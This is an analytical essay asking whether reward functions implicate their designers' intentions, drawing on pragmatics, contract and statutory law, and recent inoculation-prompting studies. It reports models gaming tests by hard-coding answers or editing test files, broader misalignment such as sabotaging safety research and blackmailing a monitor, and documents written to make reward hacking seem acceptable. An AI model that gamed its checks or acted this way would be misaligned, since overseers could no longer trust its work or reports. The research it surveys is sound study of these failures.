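Pragmatic program synthesis shows what a more communicative choice would look like. Program synthesis generates a program from a description of what it should do, often a few examples. Many programs usually fit the same examples. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that also takes into account whether a rational user would have chosen those examples to convey each program.

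Suppose a user wants one of three programs, which pick out even numbers, multiples of 3 and multiples of 6, and the system considers them equally likely. She can give 6, 8 or 9 as her one example of a number the program should pick out. If she gives 6, all three programs fit, so a system that considers only whether a program fits the example gives each a probability of 1/3.

A user who wanted even numbers could have chosen 8, which fits only that program. By the same rule as in the apple example, she chooses 6 with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A user who wanted multiples of 3 also chooses 6 with probability 1/4, because she could have chosen 9, which fits only multiples of 3. A user who wanted multiples of 6 has no other suitable example, so she chooses 6 with probability 1. The pragmatic system therefore weights the three programs at 1/4, 1/4 and 1, and gives multiples of 6 a probability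 of 2/3.

| Program | Fits 6 | Chance that a user who wants it gives 6 | System's belief on seeing 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | Yes | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Multiples of 3 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Multiples of 6 | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

Taken literally, the example means only that the program should pick out 6. The rest of its meaning comes from the user's decision not to give 8 or 9. Pu and colleagues asked people to describe patterns on a grid by giving examples. People communicated more effectively with the researchers' system than with one that didn't reason about their choice of examples.

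The user's choice is informative because she gives the example to a system that has to work out what she wants, and she knows what else she could have shown it. If she were only adding examples until the output looked right on her own spreadsheet, she might choose 6 over 8 just because she saw 6 first. The pragmatic system could then become too confident, like the robot that mistook someone walking to work for a teacher. The extra information depends on how people choose their examples, so it would disappear if they chose them the way most designers seem to choose coefficients.

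### From live trainers to authors of code

Findings about live trainers apply most directly to people who reward a machine by hand. Even this is somewhat uncertain, because Ho and colleagues told participants they were teaching dogs or a child and did not test how people teach something they know is a robot. But a machine that treats such feedback as a quantity to maximise is likely to miss what some of its trainers are trying to tell it.

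They apply less well to written reward functions. Booth and colleagues' experts also tended to judge one step at a time, which gives some support to the idea that the boat's points carried a message its learning algorithm missed. If somebody had added the points to mean "you're going the right way", circling to collect them would be a misreading, and an action-signalling learner might have avoided it. But the OpenAI team took the points from the game, and nobody on the team had judged that hitting a target in the lagoon was a step in the right direction.

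Programmers also know more about the learner than the dog trainers did. Ho and colleagues' participants could reasonably expect a dog or a child to understand praise. An engineer who writes a reward for Q-learning knows that the algorithm will add it up. She may write "hitting a target is good" as a trainer says "good dog", but she can't reasonably expect the algorithm to take it that way, so her reward fails Grice's third condition.

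## The norms of the field as context

Defenders can reply that a designer doesn't have to put everything she wants into the reward, because her field's conventions supply the rest. Programmers know that a system should earn a game score by playing the game, and that passing tests should mean that a program works. On this view, a designer who rewards a system for passing tests doesn't need to add "by writing working code", just as someone who asks a guest to shut the door doesn't need to add "and leave it shut".

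### Who knows the conventions

Some of these conventions are written down. The rules of a programming contest may forbid entrants from copying the expected answers into their programs. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, often keep separate rankings for runs that exploit glitches and runs that don't. But such rules cover a particular contest or game, and designers don't normally attach similar rules to a reward function. Programmers probably learn the convention about tests mostly from teachers and colleagues who reject code that does nothing except pass the tests.

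A policy that receives only game states has no access to the field's norms, but a language model does, because it learns from text in which people argue about testing, cheating and fair play. METR's results suggest that o3 had learned the convention about tests, at least as it applied to many tasks, and used its exploits anyway.

People who know a convention also depart from it when their pay depends on a measured result. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The teachers know that the scores should reflect what pupils have learned, but they may still spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to remove this incentive by paying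 a fixed salary than to rely on the convention.

Designers could try to write the conventions into the reward as extra rules. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, doubt that this works for standards that people apply intuitively. They argue that anything that maximises a quantity within explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what they allow. If a factory may release 10 tonnes of a pollutant and every tonne raises its profit, it will release exactly 10. A small mistake in the rule can then allow something harmful. The theorem they use covers linear problems, and they accept that the result doesn't hold in general. They prefer principles that human judges can apply case by case. The conventions about games and tests already work roughly this way, with somebody looking at the result and deciding whether it counts.

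### Boxes and a vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, compare reward functions with incomplete contracts. The parties to a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 presumably don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten, even though the contract may look complete. Most of the reasons contracts have such gaps have counterparts in reward design.

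| Why a contract has gaps | Counterpart in a reward |
|---|---|
| The parties didn't think of every circumstance | The designer didn't foresee a side effect |
| Drafting more terms would cost too much | Engineering more terms would cost too much |
| A court couldn't verify whether a condition held | No known method can learn from the reward that the designer would need |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designer plans to revise the reward later |
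| The parties leave a question for a court to settle | The designer leaves a question for someone else to settle |

Courts and communities fill many of the gaps in contracts with implied terms, which bind the parties even though the contract doesn't state them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a case from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and after training, a vase appears in its path. If its reward covers only boxes, the robot will ignore the vase, whereas a human mover with an equivalent contract will walk around it.

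Suppose a client pays the mover $2 a box. In an hour she can carry 30 boxes by the short route, breaking the vase, or 25 by going around it. Under the written terms, she earns $60 by the short route and $50 by the long one. But if she breaks the vase, a court could order her to pay the $40 it was worth, which would leave her with $20. A robot with a reward of 2 per box faces the same choice, but no court can deduct the value of the vase from its reward.

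| | Short route, vase broken | Long route, vase intact |
|---|---|---|
| Mover's pay under the written terms | $60 | $50 |
| Mover's pay after damages | $20 | $50 |
| Robot's reward as written | 60 | 50 |
| Robot's reward with a predicted penalty of 40 | 20 | 50 |

The last row shows what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want engineers to achieve. The robot would have to predict that people would condemn it for breaking the vase, and count that condemnation as a penalty. Any penalty above 10 would make it take the long way round. Human movers do both because they risk damages, a bad reputation and lost work, and because they have learned to feel guilt and shame. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human goals and values, will need this kind of support from outside the reward.

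This is a proposal for future machines. It gives no reason to think that a reward already carries an implied term about vases when the learner can't consult the norms that would supply that term.

### From implied terms to implicatures

An implied term can coincide with an implicature. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the client can anticipate, when he makes the contract, that the mover will work out that she should avoid things like vases. A client who relies on this may implicate that the mover should carry the boxes with ordinary care, much as Grice's passer-by implicates that the garage is open without thinking separately about its opening hours.

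But the term binds the parties whether or not the client relied on anything. Suppose a law makes movers liable for breakages whatever their contracts provide. If the client has never heard of this law, he can't have implicated what it requires. He also can't cancel the term by adding "and I don't mind breakages", as a speaker could cancel an implicature. An implicature can also fail to become a term. If the client mentions while signing that he will be moving his whole office next month, he may implicate that good work will lead to another job, but a court would be very unlikely to make him hire the mover again.

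For example, parties who leave a question for a court to settle can't have meant the court's answer, because neither knew what it would be.

The same distinction between norms and implicatures applies to rewards. Researchers might all agree that a system trained on a racing game has failed if it never finishes a race, even if its designer gave no thought to finishing. Their norm would determine what counts as success, although she had implied nothing about finishing. An appeal to norms can therefore justify calling a system's behaviour a fault without showing that the system missed an implicature.

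### Statutes

Legislators write statutes for people who mostly can't ask them what they meant, whereas contracts usually follow a negotiation. This makes statutes the closest human comparison for a reward function, and legal theorists dispute whether statutes carry implicatures.

In *The pragmatics of legal language* (2008), the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argues that some normative questions are settled in ordinary conversation but remain open and contentious in law. *Implicatures in Judicial Opinions* (Shardimgaliev, 2019) explains that Marmor regards legislation as "strategic" speech, in which readers can't presume the usual degree of cooperation. Legislators often have to compromise on wording. One group may vote for a text intending it to implicate something, while another intends it to implicate the opposite, and together they may intend to leave the matter undecided.

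Marmor also thinks that legislators engage in doubletalk. *Disguised Legislation?* (Shardimgaliev, 2017) discusses Marmor's example of a campaign finance law. Legislators may want voters to believe that the law strictly limits donations, but want the courts to allow them freely. Marmor concludes that such a law has no single implied content.

His critics reply that ordinary conversation has uncooperative elements too, a point Shardimgaliev credits to Timothy Endicott. Shardimgaliev adds that doubletalk depends on a presumption of cooperation, since without it neither voters nor judges would draw the inferences legislators want them to draw. Shardimgaliev also argues that statutes are addressed to legal experts, so the experts' interpretation determines what a statute communicates, and the public only overhears. If reward functions worked the same way, their implicatures would be for the colleagues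 who review the code, and a learner would at best overhear them.

Statutes may contain few implicatures. Shardimgaliev finds many reliable ones in judges' written opinions but takes no position on legislation for lack of examples. Nicholas Allott and Benjamin Shaer, whose research Shardimgaliev cites, think implicatures are rare in statutes because drafters try to make everything explicit. A programmer has an even stronger reason to be explicit, because a computer will run only what she writes.

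Allott and Shaer (2017), in *The Illocutionary Force of Laws*, also reject Marmor's view that a provision that creates a crime directs people to do something. A rule that awards 10 points for hitting a target may likewise settle only how the program calculates the score, without directing anyone to hit targets.

### A shop that closed for a few minutes

Levenbook (2024) offers defenders more help in *Beyond Legislative Intent*, which discusses a Canadian by-law that required drug shops to be closed at 10 p.m. every day. One company closed its shop at 10, reopened it a few minutes later and claimed to have complied. The court held that it hadn't. If software had done this, researchers would call it specification gaming.

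Levenbook explains the case without referring to what the lawmakers intended. She argues that competent readers share a norm of normality, by which a statute refers to the normal type of act unless its wording indicates otherwise. A shop normally closes for the night, so the by-law meant that the shop could not reopen until morning. If the same norm applied to rewards, "points for hitting targets" would mean points for hitting them in the normal course of a race, and "a reward for passing the tests" would mean a reward for passing them with a program that works.

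She thinks that such norms can produce a meaning that nobody intended. One of her examples is a church sign that read "Don't let worries kill you. Let the church help." The church didn't intend to offer help with killing anyone, but on her view a reader who notices that meaning hasn't misunderstood the language. If she is right, and if there are similar norms for rewards, a reward function could mean more than its designer intended.

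Designers and learners probably share no such norms. On Levenbook's account, readers help create the norms by how they fill in missing words, and a policy that receives only numbers has no words to fill in. Her norm could apply to an English description of a reward, but the program awards the points whenever a target goes down, whereas a court in the Canadian case could refuse to count a few minutes as closing.

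Levenbook also confines her claim to implicitures, which fill out what somebody says. For example, "I haven't done my homework" normally means that the speaker hasn't done her current homework. An implicature is a further message, like the low opinion of a candidate that a reader infers from Grice's reference letter. If "in the normal course of a race" were an impliciture of the scoring rule, a system that ignored it would depart from what the rule itself meant, rather than follow the rule and miss an implicature.

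Even competent readers can disagree about what is normal. In *Smith v. United States*, a man who had offered to trade an automatic weapon for drugs received a heavier penalty under a statute covering anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug trafficking crime. Levenbook thinks the statute implied use as a weapon, as Justice Scalia argued in his dissent. *Conversational Implicatures and Legal Texts* (2016) describes how courts also often restrict a statute's scope on legal grounds that don't depend on what anyone conveyed, so a gap between a statute's literal and legal meaning doesn't prove that the legislators implied anything.

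### Davis's objections to Grice

Wayne Davis, who denies that meaning requires an audience, also rejects Grice's explanation of how implicatures arise. His chief objection is that speakers can nearly always cooperate in more than one way, so the maxims don't meet Grice's determinacy condition, which requires them to single out one implicature.

In *The role of Gricean determinacy and the strength condition*, Company (2019) gives the example of a hunter caught in a blizzard who shouts "It is a fine day!" On Grice's account, we work out that he means the opposite because he would otherwise be saying something he believes is false. But a hunter who loved blizzards could say the same thing sincerely and be just as cooperative. We can tell that the hunter is being ironic only if we already know what he thinks of the weather.

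The maxims also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that stating something outright is always clearer than implicating it, so the demand for clarity counts against every implicature. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to finish a race would be clearer if she added a bonus for finishing.

Company accepts much of this but defends Grice's petrol example. Davis suggested that the passer-by's remark about a garage could be a secret code for "I have a can of petrol in my car". Company replies that the driver would then be decoding the remark, not inferring an implicature from it. Company also argues that the driver's request is so specific that only one supposition makes sense of the answer.

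A reward doesn't answer a specific request. Someone who trains a system on a game's score may want it to play well, to match a published result, to test how thoroughly an algorithm explores, or to find a strategy that no human has tried. The choice of score makes sense given any of these aims. Grice allows an implicature to be a disjunction of the possible explanations, but a learner couldn't work out from "play well or show me something new" whether to exploit a bug.

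### Intention and convention

Defenders could say that the norms of the field pick out the right supposition. Whether this produces an implicature depends on what theory replaces Grice's. Davis offers separate accounts of what speakers and sentences implicate.

What a speaker implicates depends on her intentions. Hearers can infer her intentions from her tone, her habits or what she says when asked, and the conversational maxims are only further evidence. A norm of the field would be evidence of the same kind. If nearly everyone who rewards a system for passing tests wants working code, a designer who uses that reward probably wants it too. But she implicates that she wants working code only if she intends to express this by choosing the reward, and a designer who just wants training to succeed has no such intention.

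What a sentence implicates depends on convention. When someone asks whether any athletes smoke, the answer "Some do" suggests that not all of them do, but the logically equivalent answer "Yes" doesn't. Davis attributes this to a custom of using "some" in this way, which persists because it is useful and because others already follow it. Such customs can differ between languages. English speakers say "a car is a car" to suggest that one is as good as another, while the Polish equivalent suggests something uniquely good about cars.

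This part of Davis's theory fits the appeal to norms best, because a convention could give a reward function an implicature that its designer never thought of. But it would have to be a convention of using rewards to convey something, and the existing norms are about how people should earn scores and pass tests. Similarly, it is customary to eat soup with a spoon, but a waiter who serves soup doesn't implicate that the diner should use one.

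| Theory | What a field's norm could contribute | What else the theory requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | Background knowledge for working out an implicature | A single belief that cooperation requires, which the designer thinks the learner can work out |
| Davis on speakers | Evidence of what the designer intended | An intention to express it through the reward |
| Davis on sentences | Nothing, unless it is a norm about what rewards convey | A custom of giving and taking rewards in that sense |
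| Levenbook on implicitures | Part of the text's meaning, whatever its author intended | Readers who share the norm |

A language model that knows programmers' habits could meet some of these requirements, particularly if its designer wrote the reward function for it to read, but a learner that receives only numbers meets none of the requirements that concern an audience.

### When norms conflict

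Suppose two teams train the same algorithm on the same game, with the score as the reward, and both systems find a bug that doubles their points. One team, engineers testing control software, records the behaviour as a fault. The other, researchers studying how machines discover strategies, publishes it as a surprising solution. The reward functions are identical, so if norms fill in what a reward function leaves unstated, they must rule out exploiting the bug for the first team and allow it for the second.

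Davis's theory can accommodate this, since two fields could have different conventions, as English and Polish do. On Grice's theory, each team would have to expect its system to know which field it was working for. Knowing the norms of both fields wouldn't be enough.

Suppose a system does know both sets of norms. Exploiting the bug is worth 5 to the researchers and −20 to the engineers, and leaving it alone is worth 0 to either. If p is the probability that the system is working for researchers, exploiting the bug has an expected value of

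5p − 20(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A system that thought the two fields equally likely should leave the bug alone, because exploiting it would be worth −7.5 on average. Like Rob avoiding the lava, it would be acting out of caution, without having worked out what its designers wanted.

Members of one team can disagree too. One may favour rewarding the score because it should produce good racing, and another because it might produce something new. They may settle on it because it leaves open which aim matters, as Marmor's legislators settle on a vague text. Skoczeń's *The strategic principle and the maxim of selectivity* describes strategic speech as occurring mostly in contexts that can support even contradictory inferences. Here, nobody could say which member's wish the reward implied.

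Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the same difficulty about the vase. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make their recovery less likely. They therefore want a machine to be able to predict how the people around it would judge an action, rather than have engineers build one community's norms into it.

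A human mover who can't predict this can ask a lawyer, and if she and her client disagree, a court can settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need similar institutions of their own. An ordinary training run has none, and when the system finds the bug, the program adds the points and the algorithm updates the policy, usually before anyone has seen what happened.

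## Instructions that surround a reward in language-model training

A language model in training usually receives instructions in English as well as a reward, and the instructions could resolve questions that the reward and the norms of the field leave open. Researchers can measure how much the instructions matter by changing only the instructions and keeping the rest of the training the same. Inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025, comes close to such a test. During training, a developer adds an instruction that asks for or permits some unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model, hoping that the model will misbehave less.

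### The same answers with different instructions

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, apply the technique to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect requests x and answers y that show the unwanted behaviour. For example, each request might include a programming problem and one test, and each answer might be a program that passes only that test.
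2. Add an instruction to each request that asks for this behaviour, which gives a new request x′.
3. Train the model to give the original answers y to the new requests x′.
4. Remove the instruction and compare the model with one trained on the original pairs of x and y.

Both fine-tuned models learn from identical answers, so any systematic difference between them comes from the added words. This comparison bears less directly on the question about rewards, because fine-tuning uses example answers instead. Reinforcement learning does use rewards, and the developer can keep the reward function fixed, but the comparison is less clean because the instruction also changes what the model tries and therefore which rewards it earns.

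In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2-7B, on Python solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the visible test. They then gave the trained models new problems, each with two hidden tests. Models trained with the inoculation instructions solved more problems correctly and cheated less than a model trained without them. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than it had before training. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and later use doesn't produce the full effect by itself.

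They found a similar pattern with three other kinds of unwanted behaviour.

| What the answers taught | Instruction that helped | Instruction that helped less |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the answer to a test | Write code that works only on this test | Don't write any code in C# |
| Rating a restaurant review higher if it mentions ambiance | Rate reviews that mention ambiance higher | Rate reviews that mention another topic higher |
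| Agreeing with a user's arithmetic | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Respond as if the user's solution is correct |
| Writing harassing replies | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply | Answer in English |

Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. However, in the arithmetic example, changing one of the words "behave" and "respond" to the other made the instruction much less effective, even though they mean nearly the same thing there.

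### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning in November 2025 while studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave on a narrow task also misbehaves on unrelated ones. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks and then, in other settings, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When a training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training.

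Dubiński and colleagues add that MacDiarmid's group also tried attaching a permissive prompt to finished transcripts and fine-tuning a model on them. The model was still misaligned, especially on tasks where it acts on its own. Such a prompt may therefore work better if the model is responding to it when it cheats. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, also points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning needed quite specific ones.

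In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where they could identify cheating exactly. A model has to combine a set of numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to reach a target, such as 57. It can also edit the file that tests its answer. The model earns a reward if the test passes, and a separate check, not used in training, shows whether it really solved the problem.

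In one experiment, researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 96% of problems. In another run, they added a text about a loophole to the training requests and removed it afterwards.

| Text in training | Text when tested | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 96% |
| Yes | Yes | Nearly 100% |
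| Yes | No | Almost none |

A second model, Qwen3-8B, also cheated almost every time with the text and hardly ever without it. The reward function was the same throughout, so the reward alone doesn't determine what a model will do later. However, inoculation lowered the rate of correct solutions early in training, and the rate only partly recovered.

The added text says that the model can change the test to make it always pass, and that the test will then "pass perfectly". It doesn't tell the model to do this, but Khalifa and colleagues describe it as an instruction to exploit the loophole. A reader would probably take it that way too, since there is little other reason to mention a loophole to someone who has to pass a test. The text therefore seems to have an implicature, like the remark about the garage. But this implicature belongs to the text, because the reward function was the same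 without the text. The results also don't show that the models inferred the implicature, because cheating earned rewards whether or not they did.

### A belief taught through documents

If a prompt works by informing a model that cheating is acceptable, a model that already believes this might not need the prompt. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this idea in *Shallow Beliefs* by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. One document retells the CoastRunners boat story and claims that finding loopholes later became the basis of a robust approach to trustworthy AI.

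The documents seemed to work. The model described reward hacking favourably, kept doing so when challenged, and gave better ratings to its own cheating programs.

Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to train a model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating. All the runs included hints about how to cheat. Some also included an inoculation prompt, such as a statement that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. After training, they averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for its own benefit.

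| Training before and during reinforcement learning | Runs | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| No documents, no inoculation prompt | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents, no inoculation prompt | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| No documents, inoculation prompt | 5 | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |

The documents made the outcome worse. In the first two rows, every run with documents scored higher than every run without them. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so the probability of this happening by chance in a given row is 1/126, or about 0.008.

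This is evidence against the idea that inoculation works by giving the model a belief about cheating. One inoculation prompt became unreliable on the model trained with documents, even though the prompt repeated the documents' message. This counts against the reply that the model had the general belief but failed to apply it to the task at hand. Jose and Stastny think that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. Documents could also create a new association, since models that had read about a link between reward hacking and certain ethical views showed those views after learning to cheat.

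The benefit of the prompt isn't certain either. Jose and Stastny reproduced it, but they mention that Golechha and colleagues tried to replicate it and found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

### Prompts without the relevant meaning

There are two main explanations of why the added words matter. The first is that they change what the rewarded behaviour signifies, since cheating suggests obedience when it was requested and bad character when it wasn't. The second is that the model simply learns to associate the behaviour with those words and shows less of it when they are missing.

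A prompt's effect on training can depend on its meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the one by Wichers and colleagues, compared four prompts while training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment when no prompt is used. Describing the model as a "malicious, evil assistant" or telling it that its code often had subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment. A placebo worded much like the second prompt, but with no mention of errors, didn't work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

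Tan and colleagues suggest that, when trained without the prompt, a model picks up malign intent from the insecure code and shifts towards a malicious character, while the prompt explains the intent away. In support of this, their inoculated models still wrote insecure code when tested without the prompt but rarely became misaligned more broadly.

An instruction's relevant meaning can also come from earlier training. Tan and colleagues taught a model to reply in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" during this second round reduced the model's tendency to speak Spanish about as much as explicitly stating that it always speaks Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. This supports either explanation, since "Bob" doesn't mean Spanish in English and had become a cue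 for it only through the earlier training.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, described the evaluator in the prompt. In their reinforcement-learning experiment, a model had to judge whether a user had added two numbers correctly. It earned 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how suggestible the evaluator was. Agreeing with a mistaken user therefore earned more than correcting him only when s was above 1. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, lower than any value the model had seen.

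| Labels in training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled, so that they didn't match the reward | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The shuffled labels used the same words as the correct ones, so the improvement came from the match between description and reward. The improvement was unreliable, since three of the nine runs with correct labels failed to learn the pattern. The model could also have extended a numerical trend down to 0% without understanding anything about evaluators. But the experiment shows that describing how a reward works can change what a model learns from that reward.

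### Prompts that mean the opposite

A listener should treat an instruction and its negation differently. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models often treat them alike. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When they later asked a model trained without inoculation for its name in this format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time.

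They then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave the name in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the prompt brought it back in nearly all of them. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of answers from some models, but in no answers from others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought it back.

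The effect varied with the method. A different inoculation prompt about a well-known 20th-century person left the model vulnerable only to very similar prompts. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When it trained on its own answers, the original prompt caused misalignment in 11.6% of answers, and a prompt with the opposite meaning caused none. When it trained on another model's answers, the original prompt caused misalignment in 21.6% of answers.

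Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included another model's reasoning also reduced misalignment. The original prompt then caused misalignment in 3.1% of answers, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning provides a reason for the false answers, such as that the user wants them, which would support the first explanation. But the rate was also lower, at 6.3%, when they deleted the reasoning and left only its empty markers, so the content of the reasoning can account for only part of the drop.

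Other experiments also find that models respond more to the cue than to the meaning of the whole sentence. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word for a kind of quarantine. Negated prompts containing this word often still brought out the unwanted behaviour, but so did prompts that replaced the word with English synonyms, which suggests that the cue had spread to related words. Both effects varied widely in strength between training runs. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow such cues by adding examples of good behaviour under neutral, unrelated and negated prompts.

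### Facts about Venus

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that part of the benefit of inoculation prompting comes from training with a fixed prompt, whatever it says, and then removing it. They call this conditionalization. The model learns to associate a behaviour with whatever was always present in training, and shows the behaviour less when that is absent. They tested irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise".

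The effect of irrelevant prompts depended on the task. They partly or fully suppressed some of what a model learned when it was trained to give playful answers in French, but made both habits spread more when it was trained to write Spanish in capitals. One irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from conditionalization, and each of their data points comes from a single training run.

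*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings. If the prompt's effect depended only on its meaning, it should persist when the wording changes. Rewording the request for playfulness restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. But when the model learned from examples of reward hacking, rewording removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment, so at least in that case, the protection depended heavily on the model seeing the same words each time.

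Inoculation may work without words. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is present in training and that no user can type. Africa and Holmes replace it with a new token, a unit of text that they first train to stand for the unwanted behaviour and then remove from the finished model. On their main tasks, models trained with an improved form of ordinary inoculation gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when the prompt included the English label. Models trained with the new token did so at most 8% of the time. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method leaves the behaviour in the model, behind an input that users can't reach.

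The cue may be the internal state that a prompt produces in the model, rather than the prompt's exact words or ordinary meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the state produced by each new prompt with the state produced by the training prompt. The more similar the two were, the more of the suppressed behaviour returned. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than text-only measures of similarity in wording or meaning, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

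### How a request and a cue can work together

A calculation shows how meaning can matter even if the model only learns associations. Suppose the log-odds of cheating, log(p/(1 − p)), are g + c, where g is the model's general tendency to cheat and c is what the training prompt adds. Before training, g is −3, which gives a 5% chance of cheating without the prompt. Training raises g + c to 3, which gives a 95% chance with the prompt. Gradient descent raises g and c by equal amounts because they affect the total equally.

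Without an added prompt, g has to rise by 6. With an irrelevant prompt, c starts at 0, so g and c each rise by 3. With a request to cheat, c might start at 5, because the model already tends to follow instructions. The total of g and c is then 2 before training, so each needs to rise by only 0.5.

| Training prompt | c before training | g after training | Cheating with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
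| None | – | 3 | 95% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Request to cheat | 5 | −2.5 | 8% |

The irrelevant prompt gives some protection, as Riché and Warncke sometimes found, but the request gives much more, as Wichers and colleagues found. Cheating returns to 95% when either prompt is put back. A new prompt that shares some words with the old one might also bring back part of c, whatever the new prompt means.

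This is close to another suggestion by Tan and colleagues, that a prompt makes the behaviour less surprising and so leaves training with less to change. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the team behind the Wichers paper says the team originally thought the technique worked by making the instructions agree with what training reinforced. The member now thinks it works by prompting the model to behave worse than the examples do, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

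The calculation doesn't explain why some instructions worked very well even though none of them made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, which means c should have started near 0. It also treats cheating as a single tendency, but Tan and colleagues' models learned to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious. Still, it shows that an instruction can work because of its meaning even if the model doesn't interpret the reward.

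The evidence best fits a mixture of the two explanations. Association with any fixed cue can't explain why the placebo failed, and understanding the prompt as a person would can't explain why the opposite prompt sometimes worked as a trigger.

### What the prompt is about

Even if the words do change what cheating signifies, that wouldn't give the reward an implicature. When an actor shouts on stage, the script keeps us from taking his shouting as a sign that he is angry, but it doesn't make the shouting a message from the playwright about her own wishes. Likewise, on Tan and colleagues' account, the prompt affects what the examples show about the assistant that produced them, whereas Grice's hearer would be working out what the person giving the reward meant.

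The prompt, by contrast, is plainly an utterance. Someone writes it in English, and it works partly because the model can follow it. The models in these experiments are therefore a much better audience than the boat's policy. But most inoculation prompts state the request or permission outright and leave nothing to infer. They also don't convey that the developer asks for cheating in training because she hopes the model won't cheat later, and the technique doesn't require the model to work this out.

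Defenders could reply that the words and the reward form one message. When a customer points at a cake and says "that one", the baker needs both the gesture and the words to identify the cake, and receives both. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, the model receives the prompt, while the reward goes to the algorithm that updates the model. In fine-tuning, there is no reward to combine with the words.

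Words can also give meaning to something that had none, as when a host announces that a bell will mean dinner. When human trainers were told how a learner would interpret their silence, they used silence differently. A developer could similarly tell a model that a reward of 1 will mean "this is what I wanted" and then show it each reward. That would make the reward a signal, and it might even carry implicatures. Khalifa and colleagues' standard prompt states that the model will earn a reward only if the test passes and the format is right. This describes when the program gives out rewards but doesn't give them a meaning.
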